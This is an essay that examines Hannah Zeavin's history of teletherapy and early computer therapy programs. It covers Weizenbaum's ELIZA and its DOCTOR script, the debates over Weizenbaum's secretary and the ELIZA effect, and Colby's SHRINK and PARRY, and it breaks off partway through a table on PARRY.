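# Hannah Zeavin on ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum and early computer therapy

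## Zeavin's argument that therapy has always used media

Hannah Zeavin is a historian of psychotherapy and media technology at the University of California, Berkeley. Her first book, *The Distance Cure* (MIT Press, 2021), is a history of teletherapy, or therapy conducted at a distance through media such as letters, radio, the telephone or a computer. One chapter covers early computer programs that played the therapist, including ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, and SHRINK, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built at Stanford to treat patients. Her view of these programs rests on a broader argument that therapy has always used media, and much of her evidence for it does not involve computers.

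Zeavin came to the subject from media studies. She finished her doctorate at New York University in 2018, and in her dissertation, listed on NYU's *Hannah Zeavin* page as "The Communication Cure", she already argued that teletherapy is as old as psychoanalysis. She was a lecturer when the book came out. By December 2025, according to The Yale Review's *Hannah Zeavin*, she was associate professor of the history of science at Berkeley and a founding editor of *Parapraxis*, a magazine about psychoanalysis. In an April 2021 interview with Emaline Friedman for the website Mad in America, she said that she had volunteered on and off for about six years at a crisis hotline, a kind of teletherapy, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that this had shaped her approach to the research.

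The book has five chapters and a coda. In *The Distance Cure*, a 2021 interview named after the book, Zeavin told Charlie Williams that it starts with Freud's letters and goes on to the "mass intimacy" of broadcasting, the "intimate stranger" of the suicide hotline, "auto-intimacy" with computer programs, and therapy over the internet. She had finished the manuscript before the lockdowns began, and added the coda, on the pandemic, later.

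### Three parties, and Freud's letters

Zeavin counts three parties in talk therapy instead of the usual two: the patient, the therapist and the medium between them. Her reason is partly historical. Freud at first laid his hands on patients as part of hypnosis. After he gave that up for talking, she told Friedman, some distance always separated therapist and patient, even in the same room, and they had to bridge it somehow. In his MindSite News review of her book, *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy*, David Tuller takes the medium to include the rules and customs of the session itself. Elizabeth Ellcessor's *Book Review* quotes Zeavin's explanation that people overlook the medium because media "first facilitate" treatment "and then are put out of mind".

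This may not establish much, because if a medium is anything that passes between two people, all therapy has one more or less by definition. *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, Danielle Carr's June 2022 review of the book in The Nation, calls the concept "vertiginously broad". But accepting the triad changes the question. Instead of asking whether a telephone has spoiled unmediated therapy, one has to ask what a telephone makes easier or harder than a room does, which media scholars call its affordances.

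The boundaries of "teletherapy" are also loose. Zeavin told Daniel Lempres, in *Should We Bring Them Back* (2021), that she had chosen the broadest definition, including letters, advice columns and broadcast radio. But she described Freud's letters to Williams as precursors of true teletherapy, which she limited to telecommunications. Tom Strong, reviewing the book for a counselling journal, found that she also used "therapy" rather loosely, on the basis of popular usage. A wide definition can bring a radio host or a self-help program into the history of therapy before anyone has shown that it helps.

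Zeavin's historical case begins with two treatments by mail. In 1897 Freud began to analyse himself, and he wrote about it to his friend and colleague Wilhelm Fliess. Zeavin reads these letters as the analysis itself, whereas most scholars have read them as reports of work that Freud did alone. In her reading, Fliess was the object of Freud's transference, the psychoanalytic term for feelings from earlier relationships that a patient directs at the analyst. Benjamin Wurgaft, in Bookforum's *The Interpretation of Screens*, calls this an intriguing revision but thinks that only a closer reading of the surviving letters could settle it. Even that might not be enough, because Freud burned Fliess's letters, as Zeavin notes in Somatosphere's *Protective Distance*, her reply to a forum on the book. Those letters would show whether Fliess, the supposed therapist, did anything an analyst does.

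The case of Little Hans is well documented, but its success is less certain. Hans was a five-year-old in Vienna who was so afraid of horses that he wouldn't leave the house. His father, a follower of Freud's, sent Freud written reports on the boy, and Freud wrote back with advice and questions to ask him. Freud met Hans only once. The founder of psychoanalysis therefore conducted a treatment almost entirely by post, and he published it as a case. Zeavin told Lempres that "it helped".

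Carr cites a 1963 analysis of the father's transcripts, which found that he had prompted Hans's answers, for instance by suggesting that Hans had wanted his mother to drop his baby sister in the bath. Hans would distractedly agree, and the father would mail the result to Freud as confirmation of Freud's theories. A father can ask leading questions in any setting, so distance wasn't the only problem. But the letters made the prompting harder to catch, since Freud saw Hans's answers only after the father had written them down. The case also fits the triad awkwardly, because it involved a patient, a distant expert, a postal service and a father who was partly the therapist and partly the channel.

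Carr notices another weakness, that the Freud chapter implicitly argues from authority. It suggests that because Freud treated patients both in person and at a distance, the two kinds of treatment must be equally legitimate. That is a good reply to anyone who calls distance a departure from the original method, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts the method itself.

### Why distance is not absence

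Zeavin then makes the point she repeats most often, that "distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is", a line Ellcessor quotes from the book. A therapist on the telephone is present despite the distance, but one who never answers, or whom the patient can't afford, is absent.

Zeavin uses the term "distanced intimacy" for the closeness that can develop between people who are apart but still attending to each other. In *Caring through things at a distance* (2023), Michael Arribas-Ayllon, a sociologist at Cardiff University, distinguishes it from telepresence. In telepresence people feel as though they are in the other place, whereas in distanced intimacy they still feel that they are where they really are, and the distance protects them, which makes it safer to disclose things. Distance is therefore part of how the treatment works, as well as an obstacle it has to overcome.

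Her most persuasive example, which she summarised for Williams, comes from the online mental health clinics of the 1990s. One patient had worked with her therapist in writing for years. At the therapist's urging she came in for a session, found that she couldn't do the work face to face, and went straight back to writing. Another example is the hotline that Bernard Mayes, a gay Anglican priest, started in San Francisco in the early 1960s, when psychiatry still classed homosexuality as an illness. He kept psychiatrists and trained social workers off the phones because he thought their professions judged the callers. Many of those callers would presumably never have gone to a clinic.

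Zeavin concludes from these examples that physical presence can't be the measure of good therapy. The examples support this if she means that presence isn't necessary. They don't show that a given patient loses nothing without it, and some therapists think the loss is large. Arribas-Ayllon interviewed 25 British therapists between August and October 2020. One, an addiction counsellor, said that giving up face-to-face work meant "losing 60% of your tools", because he could no longer see that a client looked anxious. More of his clients were relapsing, though he also blamed the lockdown for that. Other therapists in the study found new ways of relating to clients online. I think Zeavin would accept both reports, because she told Williams that she was not evangelising for teletherapy and that some of the therapies in her book were harmful.

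### Auto-intimacy

All the cases so far have a person at the far end. Zeavin uses a separate term, auto-intimacy, for cases that don't. In auto-intimacy, a media object enables a "closed circuit of self-communication" (p. 133, quoted by Ellcessor). Carr explains it as a process in which patients relate to themselves through a technology, with no other human involved.

Two questions separate it from the book's other categories.

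| Setting | Does another person address the user? | Does another person hear the user? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters to an analyst, a hotline call | Yes | Yes |
| A radio talk | Yes, along with everyone else listening | No |
| A diary | No | No |
| A mood-tracking app | Only through prompts written in advance | No, unless a clinician reads the record |
| A conversing program | No, though text comes back | No, unless someone reads the transcript |

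A diary is a clear case of someone using a medium to communicate with themselves, because the writer supplies every word and the page only stores them for later reading. A mood-tracking app is similar. Its designer has chosen the questions and the scale, which will steer what users notice about themselves, but the answers and the resulting chart are the users' own. If a therapist reviews the chart every week, the same app becomes a medium between two people.

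A program that converses doesn't fit the definition easily. The second half holds, because no other person takes part while the program runs. The first half is harder to defend, because users read sentences they didn't write. "Self-communication" is still a reasonable description when a program mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. It becomes less reasonable as the program supplies more of the content, and a large language model can supply nearly all of it. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, which credits the term to Zeavin, likens a chatbot to a journal that talks back, but an ordinary journal is a closed circuit because it doesn't reply.

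Users don't agree about it either. Briana Vecchione and her colleagues interviewed people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy* (2025), she reports that some described it as a kind of mindful journaling, which closely matches auto-intimacy. Others said that they felt heard and thought of the chatbot as a coach or a friend, even though they knew it wasn't conscious. The term is probably best used to mean that only one person is taking part, not to describe what the exchange feels like.

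Auto-intimacy also complicates the claim that therapy always has three parties, because it is unclear how to count them when the therapist is a program. In MindSite News, Tuller reads Zeavin as saying that the three become two, only one of them alive. The publisher's summary of *The Distance Cure* includes chatbots among its "therapists (broadly defined)", which would keep the number at three. *I Really Feel Heard by AI*, a study of people in China and the UK, offers a third reading, in which the medium takes over the therapist's job and leaves what Zeavin calls a "doctorless patient".

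Zeavin defends therapy by letter and telephone on the ground that the therapist is distant but not absent. That defence doesn't by itself extend to programs, because in auto-intimacy, as she defines it, there is no therapist. A program might still help, as a diary might, but defending it would require a different argument.

### Turkle, and Carr's objections

Carr identifies Zeavin's main opponent, whom Zeavin doesn't name, as Sherry Turkle, the MIT scholar who wrote *Life on the Screen* and *Reclaiming Conversation*. In Carr's summary, Turkle holds that people in the digital age have replaced talking in person with talking to and through machines, and that this has damaged something essential in human relations. Zeavin doubts that the change goes so deep, because she argues that people in the same room also depend on a medium and on a fantasy of being together.

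The identification is Carr's inference, but a plausible one. Turkle's position is slightly less absolute than the contrast suggests. Even Nathan Jurgenson, a hostile critic, grants in *Fear of Screens* that her *Reclaiming Conversation* makes some concessions to the pleasure and usefulness of smartphones. Zeavin's argument is a strong answer to Turkle's worry about talking *through* machines, but a much weaker one to her worry about talking *to* them.

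Some clinicians also disagree with her. Arribas-Ayllon cites psychoanalytic writers, including Todd Essig and Gillian Isaacs Russell, who consider distance therapy at best a disembodied simulation of the real thing. In a 2021 essay for Future, an online magazine run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Zeavin described therapists who wanted to return to the office at once. Some of them compared video sessions to sex with a condom. She replied that the office is a custom with a history, and that insisting on it also determines which patients a therapist can see.

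Carr accepts most of this but has two objections. One is that Zeavin's categories are so broad that they can hide the difference between good and bad care. "Mass intimacy" covers the wartime radio talks of the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, a station of the Algerian independence movement, and Laura Schlessinger's call-in show, which preached conservative family values. Hotlines served both San Francisco's queer community and evangelical megachurches looking for recruits. Ellcessor likes the book more but makes a similar complaint about the radio chapter, which she thinks says too little about how the radio industry differs between countries.

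The other objection is that Zeavin drops presence as the test of good therapy without replacing it. Carr thinks policy needs such a test. Looser rules on who may offer therapy let more people get care, some of it from members of their own community and some from grifters. Stricter rules make care scarcer and leave it to a profession with faults of its own.

More than a year earlier, Zeavin had told Friedman that anonymous help over the phone in 1960s San Francisco looks very different from the work of an analyst who has seen a patient five times a week for a decade. She said she wanted readers to stay with each scene before judging it, and she deliberately set aside "good or bad" while describing what each medium allowed. But she called herself more than worried about therapy apps.

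That partly answers the first objection. Zeavin's categories are meant to make cases comparable, and she clearly doesn't think that everything under one heading is equally good. It answers the second less well, because "Look at each medium in its setting" is advice about how to investigate, and two people could follow it faithfully and still disagree about whether a particular hotline was worth having. Carr's own questions (in what context, for whom, by whom and why) are similar to Zeavin's, but she also wants a verdict.

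An obvious candidate for the missing test is whether patients get better. Carr reports that Zeavin leans this way in her coda, where she complains that people emphasize therapy's setting far more than its outcomes. But the book contains little evidence about outcomes. Tuller wanted to hear from people who had called the hotlines and to know whether these therapies worked. Zeavin told Lempres that San Francisco's suicide rate halved within a year of the hotline's opening, but a before-and-after figure for one city can't show that the hotline was the cause.

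Research on teletherapy supports Zeavin against defenders of in-office therapy more strongly than the case of Little Hans does. *Therapist-Reported Differences between Teletherapy via Phone and via Videoconferencing* (2023) cites research in which treatment by phone and video reduced symptoms and was non-inferior to treatment in person, meaning that any shortfall stayed within a margin the researchers had set as acceptable. This evidence applies to live sessions with a human therapist.

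## ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case against computer therapists

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program replied on the same typewriter. ELIZA could run different sets of rules, which Weizenbaum called scripts. The best known, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. In Zeavin's terms, typing to DOCTOR is auto-intimacy, because there is no therapist at the other end. Weizenbaum came to believe that nobody should build computer therapists.

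### How DOCTOR produces a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure in *ELIZA* and printed the whole DOCTOR script. The script is mostly a list of keywords with rules attached, and some keywords have a rank. The program reads the user's sentence from left to right, looks up each word, and works from the highest-ranking keyword it finds. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but he ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The program can then ask who that is. The highest rank in DOCTOR, 50, belongs to "computer" and "machine", and the first reply listed for them is "Do computers worry you".

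While it reads, the program also swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your". It then tries to match the sentence to the patterns listed under the chosen keyword. The pattern (0 YOUR 0), for example, matches any number of words, then "your", then any number of words. When a pattern fits, the program splits the sentence into numbered pieces, and a reply template specifies which pieces to reuse.

In the paper's sample conversation, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The published rules turn this into a reply as follows.

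| Step | What the rules do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trim the sentence | No keyword comes before the comma, so the program drops everything up to it | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Find and rank keywords | "My" has rank 2. "Me" has a substitute but no reply rules, so it doesn't compete | "My" wins |
| Swap pronouns | "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
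| Try the first pattern | It needs "your" and then a family word such as "mother" | No match, since "boyfriend" isn't listed as family |
| Try the second pattern | (0 YOUR 0) | Piece 1 is empty, piece 2 is "your", piece 3 is "boyfriend made you come here" |
| Fill the first template | "Your" plus piece 3 | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

The next sentence that fits this pattern gets the next template, "Why do you say your...", so the program doesn't repeat itself until it has used every template.

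In DOCTOR, whenever "my" is the winning keyword, the program also composes an extra remark from one of four templates and puts it in a queue. At the end of the sample conversation, the woman types just "Bullies". Because this contains no keyword, the program responds with the oldest remark in the queue, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. The response looks like a therapist's insight connecting a frightened father, bullies and a domineering boyfriend. When the queue is empty, or an internal counter is in the wrong state, the program uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

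The script's rules explain much of the rest of the conversation in the same way. DOCTOR uses the templates of the family pattern in the order the script lists them. It asks to hear more about the woman's family, then asks who else takes care of her, and finally asks what else comes to mind about her father. This order makes it seem increasingly interested in her family. Its expression of sympathy, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", also comes from the script, as the first reply to a sentence in which "I am" comes before "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The pattern allows other words in between, so under the published rules someone who typed "I am not depressed" could get the same reply.

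### What the recovered code confirms

For about fifty years, almost nobody saw the original program. Most people knew ELIZA through copies, chiefly a Lisp version that spread over the early internet and a BASIC version that a hobbyist magazine printed in 1977. In 2021, Jeff Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024, but they had to write several missing functions and correct a one-character error (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

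When given the script from the 1966 paper, the restored program reproduced the famous conversation except in two places. Both failures occurred because the printout predates the published version and lacks some of its features. The program also crashes if a user types a number. I think the close match is good evidence that Weizenbaum described his program honestly, although he got at least one detail wrong. He wrote that ELIZA chose at random among the four templates for stored remarks. Hay found in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the choice in the recovered code depends on the last word the user typed.

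The restoration can't show that a real woman typed the other half of the conversation. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared the published text with drafts in the MIT archive and found that someone had tidied it up. In a version from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they don't rule out that the "young lady" was a composite or an invention. The program's rules do generate the replies, but the conversation is weak evidence about how any one person used the program.

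### Why a therapist?

Zeavin considers ELIZA's likeness to a therapist incidental. Weizenbaum's stated reason for choosing a therapist was convenience, which supports her view. He needed a conversation in which one party could know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

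Weizenbaum modelled the DOCTOR script on the followers of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy. A Rogerian therapist avoids diagnosis and advice and mostly reflects back what the patient has said, which a program can imitate by rearranging the patient's sentence. But Rogers thought that reflection helped because the therapist really understood and accepted the patient, and DOCTOR did neither.

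In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) goes further than Zeavin. He argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer types, and didn't set out to build a chatbot of any kind. He points to the title of the 1966 paper, which describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and to a passage in the paper that proposes experiments on what makes users believe they are talking to a person. He also cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a paper on such experiments.

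Shrager concedes that Weizenbaum never ran them. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA, with a different script, to study conversation. Members of the team that restored the program have different views of what it was for. In the notes to *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, Hay says that Weizenbaum wanted to demonstrate how easily people can be fooled. The two purposes overlap, since a study of misinterpretation also needs a program that people will misinterpret.

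The archive shows that ELIZA and DOCTOR were different things. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), summarising their book on the program, report at least five major versions of ELIZA and scripts that included a mathematics tutor and a Nixon parody. Later versions served as teaching software at MIT and Harvard, though their code is still missing.

This mostly vindicates Zeavin, with two reservations. First, Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the only serious scripts so far were the ones that imitated therapists. Second, the project already had a link to psychiatry, because he had earlier thanked the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby for advice on the programming tools he used to build ELIZA. The therapist role was incidental to what the program was, but it probably mattered to its success, because a script that imitated a travel agent, for example, would have failed as soon as someone asked for a fare.

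### The secretary who wanted privacy

The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. He wrote in a 1967 paper, which Berry and Ciston quote, that she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

Every published version of the story goes back to Weizenbaum, but the details vary. In a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, he invites her to the keyboard and looks over her shoulder as she types. In a later version, quoted from the chatbot designer Richard Wallace on a Seton Hill University page, she is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. This version seems to merge two anecdotes. In Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the protest about logs is a separate incident, in which he suggested examining people's conversations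 and they accused him of spying.

In many retellings, the secretary is also the young woman in the sample conversation, but Weizenbaum doesn't say so. Berry and Ciston have no doubt that the secretary used the program. In August 2024 they added that they were now fairly certain of her name but had not decided how to acknowledge her. The core of the story is probably true, since Weizenbaum published it soon after the event and it stayed the same for decades. It is less clear what she was thinking, because nobody has produced an account of it in her own words.

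Weizenbaum took the request as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later named this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of the text it produces. Berry and Ciston quote Turkle's definition, in which a little interactivity leads people to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object".

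Some users fit this description. The 1966 paper reports that a few were "very hard to convince" that they weren't typing to a human. The secretary fits it less well, because by Weizenbaum's own account she knew that ELIZA was a program. Her employer was standing behind her, reading what she typed. Wanting privacy doesn't imply that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

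The story has also drawn a feminist objection. In *Inventing ELIZA*, which reads the program's code and history together, Ciston, Berry and colleagues (2026) point out that the women in the dialogues and anecdotes have no names and confide in a "doctor", a title that would have suggested a man in the 1960s. In the story, a man understands the machine, a woman is taken in by it, and only the man explains what happened. Calling her deluded means that she made a mistake, but it doesn't explain what she wanted to write about, whether writing it did her any good, or why she might have preferred a typewriter to anyone in the office.

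Shrager objects to the diagnosis on other grounds, arguing that the illusion depends not on an abnormal error but on interpretation, which people do constantly and couldn't manage without. Weizenbaum had made a similar point to the historian Pamela McCorduck, telling her that people at cocktail parties often reply sensibly to things they haven't really understood, and that this is "not cheating".

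The delusion reading still explains part of what happened. Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by saying that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains how it works. But in his 1976 book he reported that some users kept insisting the machine really understood them, even after he explained how it worked. That counts against his earlier claim, and if his report is accurate, these users did hold a false belief.

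### Weizenbaum's argument in 1976

*Computer Power and Human Reason* makes a broad case against handing human judgement over to computers, and therapy is one of its main examples. The argument about therapy is spread over several chapters, but it comes down to roughly this:

1. To help people with their emotional problems, a helper has to take part in their experience of those problems and come to understand them, largely through empathy.
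2. That understanding comes from living a human life. People learn much of it by having a body, by depending on others as children, and by having others treat them as human, and they can't put all of it into words.
3. A computer has no such life. It may become intelligent in some sense, but its intelligence will be alien to human concerns.
4. A computer therefore can't supply what therapy requires, however plausible its replies are.
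5. Separately, some tasks shouldn't go to computers even if computers could do them. These include any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people.

The first four steps are about what computers can do, but the fifth is a moral claim that doesn't depend on them. Weizenbaum held that "an individual is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person", so in his view giving a distressed person a machine is wrong in itself, whatever the machine can do. This makes his position hard to refute with a better program, since even a large language model that never made DOCTOR's mistakes wouldn't affect the moral claim.

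I find the first step the hardest to accept as stated. It treats the helper's understanding as a requirement for help instead of offering evidence that patients do worse without it. Human therapists also misunderstand their patients, and Weizenbaum noted in 1966 that even between people, a speaker's sense of being understood may be an illusion. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

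Weizenbaum could reply that therapy is exactly the purpose for which only human understanding is enough. That reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on the second and third steps of his argument. There he would have to show that a shared human life is necessary for helping, and not just the usual way people learn to help.

### Do Zeavin and Weizenbaum disagree?

According to Zeavin, users' attachment to ELIZA turned Weizenbaum against the spread of computers into human affairs. He said much the same in the passage about delusional thinking. But a University of St Andrews lecture slide summarising his book lists attachment as one of three reactions that shocked him. The others were that therapists proposed automating therapy and that people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. The therapists may have influenced him as much as the users did. In an interview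 that Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled that most of the psychiatrists who took an interest were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for their field, though the group at Massachusetts General was more cautious.

Weizenbaum was also suspicious of AI before ELIZA existed. Shrager reproduces a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool people. He seems to have lost hope later. In 1966 he still wanted a future ELIZA to build a model of its user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, which is close to what some therapists do. Ten years later he thought nobody should put a program in a therapist's place.

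Weizenbaum's standard for therapy is human understanding, whereas Zeavin mainly argues that physical presence shouldn't be the standard. These positions are compatible for most of her examples, and one can consistently approve of therapy by telephone while rejecting therapy by computer. A volunteer on a suicide hotline has presumably been lonely and can recognise loneliness over the telephone. The second step of his argument mentions the body, but only as something the helper has lived in, so it doesn't require helper and patient to be in the same room.

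Zeavin's history and Weizenbaum's argument conflict over broadcasting. Donald Winnicott was human, but he couldn't hear the listeners to his wartime radio talks, so he couldn't take part in any one listener's troubles. Zeavin includes such talks in the history of therapy, while the first step of Weizenbaum's argument would exclude them. Little Hans is a borderline case, since nearly everything Freud understood about the boy came from the father's letters.

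The secretary's case is harder to classify. If she was using DOCTOR as a kind of diary, Zeavin's category of auto-intimacy fits what she was doing and doesn't imply that she was deluded. Weizenbaum's argument hardly applies to her, because she hadn't asked anyone for therapy and the program hadn't replaced a therapist. It applies much more directly to a hospital that gives patients a program because it is short of therapists.

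## Colby's attempts to automate psychotherapy

Kenneth Colby started with the problem of a hospital that had too few therapists. He had practised psychoanalysis before he took up computing, and over about thirty years he worked on three projects that are easy to confuse. SHRINK, in the 1960s, was meant to treat patients. PARRY, in the 1970s, imitated a patient. Overcoming Depression, released around 1991, was self-help software for home computers.

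### The case for SHRINK

Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, offered their program to mental hospitals and psychiatric centres that were short of therapists. They expected one time-shared computer, which serves many users by switching rapidly between them, to handle several hundred patients an hour. They admitted that the program wasn't ready for clinical use and the method had yet to prove beneficial. They also denied that it would replace the human therapist, who would help design and run the system and no longer be limited to one patient at a time.

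Carr, in The Nation, says more bluntly that SHRINK was explicitly intended to replace the scarce and expensive labour of clinicians by processing patients rapidly as they entered hospital. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because if a machine holds several hundred conversations an hour, therapists are no longer holding them, even if every therapist keeps a job.

Colby was comparing the program with the little care that patients in state psychiatric hospitals received. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, an excerpt from her memoir of early AI research, recalls that these patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month, if they were lucky. Colby had worked in such a hospital, according to 99% Invisible.

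Patients could type anything to SHRINK in ordinary English. In the session that Carr reproduces, a user types that they don't understand, and the program asks whether they want to. When the user says they hate it and calls it a stupid machine, SHRINK asks what they don't like about it. The user answers that it has no feelings and "cannot experience what I experience". SHRINK replies, "Tell me more about such feelings," and adds that it is trying its best to communicate.

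Most of these replies would fit Weizenbaum's DOCTOR script, since they turn the user's last statement into a question. That works badly here because the user is now talking about the program instead of their own life. A human therapist could concede the point or argue with it, but SHRINK responds to an objection as if it were another feeling to explore. The objection also closely resembles the one Weizenbaum published in 1976, that a machine can't understand people because it hasn't lived as one.

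### A dispute over credit

Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA appeared in January 1966 and Colby's paper in February, so Colby can't have been responding to the published description. Carr's claim that ELIZA "spawned imitators like SHRINK" is therefore too simple, although Colby could easily have known about ELIZA privately, because the two men had worked together. Shrager quotes a 1963 passage in which Weizenbaum thanks Colby for advice on his programming tools and says that some of their features came from trying to build something for behavioural scientists.

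Slater (2022) argues in *Chatbots* that ELIZA owed a debt to Colby, who was publishing on computer models of the mind several years earlier. But Colby's early work simulated a neurotic person's beliefs, which is very different from acting as a therapist. Slater also notes that ELIZA may have run before Colby's conversation program, and that Colby's 1966 paper alludes to this.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book confuses the order of events further. In a passage read out in avdi.codes' *012 Computer Power and Human Reason* (2023), he says he was shocked that psychiatrists hoped to turn DOCTOR into automatic therapy, and he cites the paper by Colby, Watt and Gilbert as his example. But that paper described Colby's program, not DOCTOR, and came out too early to be a reaction to DOCTOR's fame. The example makes more sense if Weizenbaum regarded Colby's program as a copy of his own.

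According to McCorduck, who was working at Stanford at the time, Weizenbaum accused Colby of ripping him off. Colby replied that they had collaborated only briefly, that he himself had contributed the program's psychiatric skills, and that Weizenbaum had done nothing to improve what was still a toy. McCorduck suspects that Weizenbaum turned to moral objections because nobody took up his complaint about credit.

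She isn't a neutral witness. She sided with Colby, and she writes that publishing her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, made Weizenbaum her determined enemy. She also misremembers at least one technical point, calling Weizenbaum's SLIP a dialect of Lisp, when Shrager shows it was a set of list-processing functions for use within Fortran. Her suspicion about Weizenbaum's motives fits poorly with his 1962 article, which already accused AI programmers of setting out to fool people.

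McCorduck gives Weizenbaum some support. She told 99% Invisible that Colby encountered ELIZA's crude caricature of therapy and thought he could put some therapeutic knowledge into it. By her account, Weizenbaum created the conversational format and Colby planned to use it to treat people. This is probably about right, but it doesn't settle whether Colby gave Weizenbaum enough credit.

### Annoyed users and absorbed ones

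Colby reported that almost everyone who talked with his program "comes to feel annoyed and frustrated by the program's responses". In Carr's summary, Zeavin contrasts these users with the people who chatted happily to ELIZA. She explains the difference by auto-intimacy, her term for relating to oneself through a technology, and argues that some forms of it suit individual self-help better than others.

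The evidence may not require that explanation. ELIZA's absorbed users are known mainly from Weizenbaum's anecdotes, and "almost everyone" is not a precise figure. Weizenbaum wrote about the reactions that alarmed him, while Colby was looking for faults to fix. If each had recorded what the other was looking for, the contrast might have been much weaker.

The programs also had different purposes. DOCTOR was a demonstration, so a user could be delighted that it answered at all. SHRINK was meant to help, so a user could reasonably ask whether it did. Timing could matter too. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy after two or three exchanges, and he was struck by the effect of "extremely short exposures". Colby's users *came* to feel annoyed, which suggests that it took a while, so the same person could be absorbed at first and annoyed later.

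Two cases do not fit this contrast. Shrager reports that researchers who used ELIZA at Massachusetts General Hospital found that its plausible conversation often led to disputes over whether the computer was intelligent. The most absorbed user in McCorduck's memoir was using Colby's program. Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, asked to see it when he visited Stanford in 1965. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and it replied, "Tell me about your family." With McCorduck and others watching, he confided his worries about his wife and children.

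This story is about one man at one demonstration, recalled more than fifty years later. McCorduck calls Colby's program "Doctor", so the man may not have been using the same version as the angry user in the transcript. But the story is about as good evidence as the one about the secretary, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The contrast between ELIZA and SHRINK is better treated as a difference between two sets of anecdotes than as a finding about the two designs.

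### Colby's reply to Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum attacked Colby at professional meetings. McCorduck told 99% Invisible that Weizenbaum called the work wicked and said Colby should be punished for it. When Weizenbaum said that humans, not machines, should listen to people's troubles, Colby's main defence was that no humans were available. According to McCorduck, Colby asked whether people in anguish should therefore be left in it.

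This is a strong reply if the program does some good and patients would otherwise get no treatment. Colby had shown the lack of treatment more convincingly than the benefit. The shortage of therapists was real, but a program that merely annoyed patients wouldn't relieve it. Colby also assumes that the number of therapists is fixed. He doesn't consider that a hospital with a machine that can handle several hundred patients an hour has less reason to hire them.

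Colby had a separate answer to the charge that computer therapy dehumanizes people. In 1967 he wrote that herding thousands of patients into large hospitals was already dehumanizing, and that computers might help restore some humanity to them. Weizenbaum held that treating someone as less than a whole person is wrong whatever the results. Colby could accept that principle and reply that the hospitals were already violating it. This doesn't show that a program treats anyone as a whole person, but it makes it harder to object to the program while accepting the hospitals.

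In a later news interview, which 99% Invisible replays, Colby disputed therapists' claim that treatment needs "a live, warm human body", saying "that's an opinion, that's not a fact". Zeavin might agree about the body, but the telephone therapy she defends still involves a human therapist, whom Colby wanted to replace with a program. His point about evidence is fair, but it applies equally to his own claim that a program could bring about therapeutic change, which was also only an opinion in the 1960s.

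He was less careful in the same interview when he said that he would sympathize with someone who typed that they were depressed, "and so will the machine". A program can print a sympathetic sentence, as DOCTOR did, but Weizenbaum disputed that this counts as sympathizing.

### PARRY, a program that plays the patient

By 1971 Colby had a working program, PARRY, that reversed the roles, with a psychiatrist typing the questions and the program answering as a paranoid patient. The aim was to test a theory of how paranoid thinking works. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, Colby and Hilf (1972) describe paranoid thinking as a change of priorities. In ordinary conversation people don't search every remark for hostile intent, but in the paranoid mode that search comes first.

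PARRY compared each sentence with stored patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. This classification changed three internal variables, called fear, anger and mistrust. Mistrust depended on fear and anger, so it rose when either did.

| The interviewer types | Classification | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are mentally ill" | Mental harm, by humiliation | Anger and mistrust rise |
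| "You belong in a hospital." | Mental harm, by subjugation | Anger and mistrust rise |
| "Does the Mafia know you are here?" | Physical threat, by inviting an attack | Fear and mistrust rise |
| "I would like to help you" | Benevolent | All three fall |

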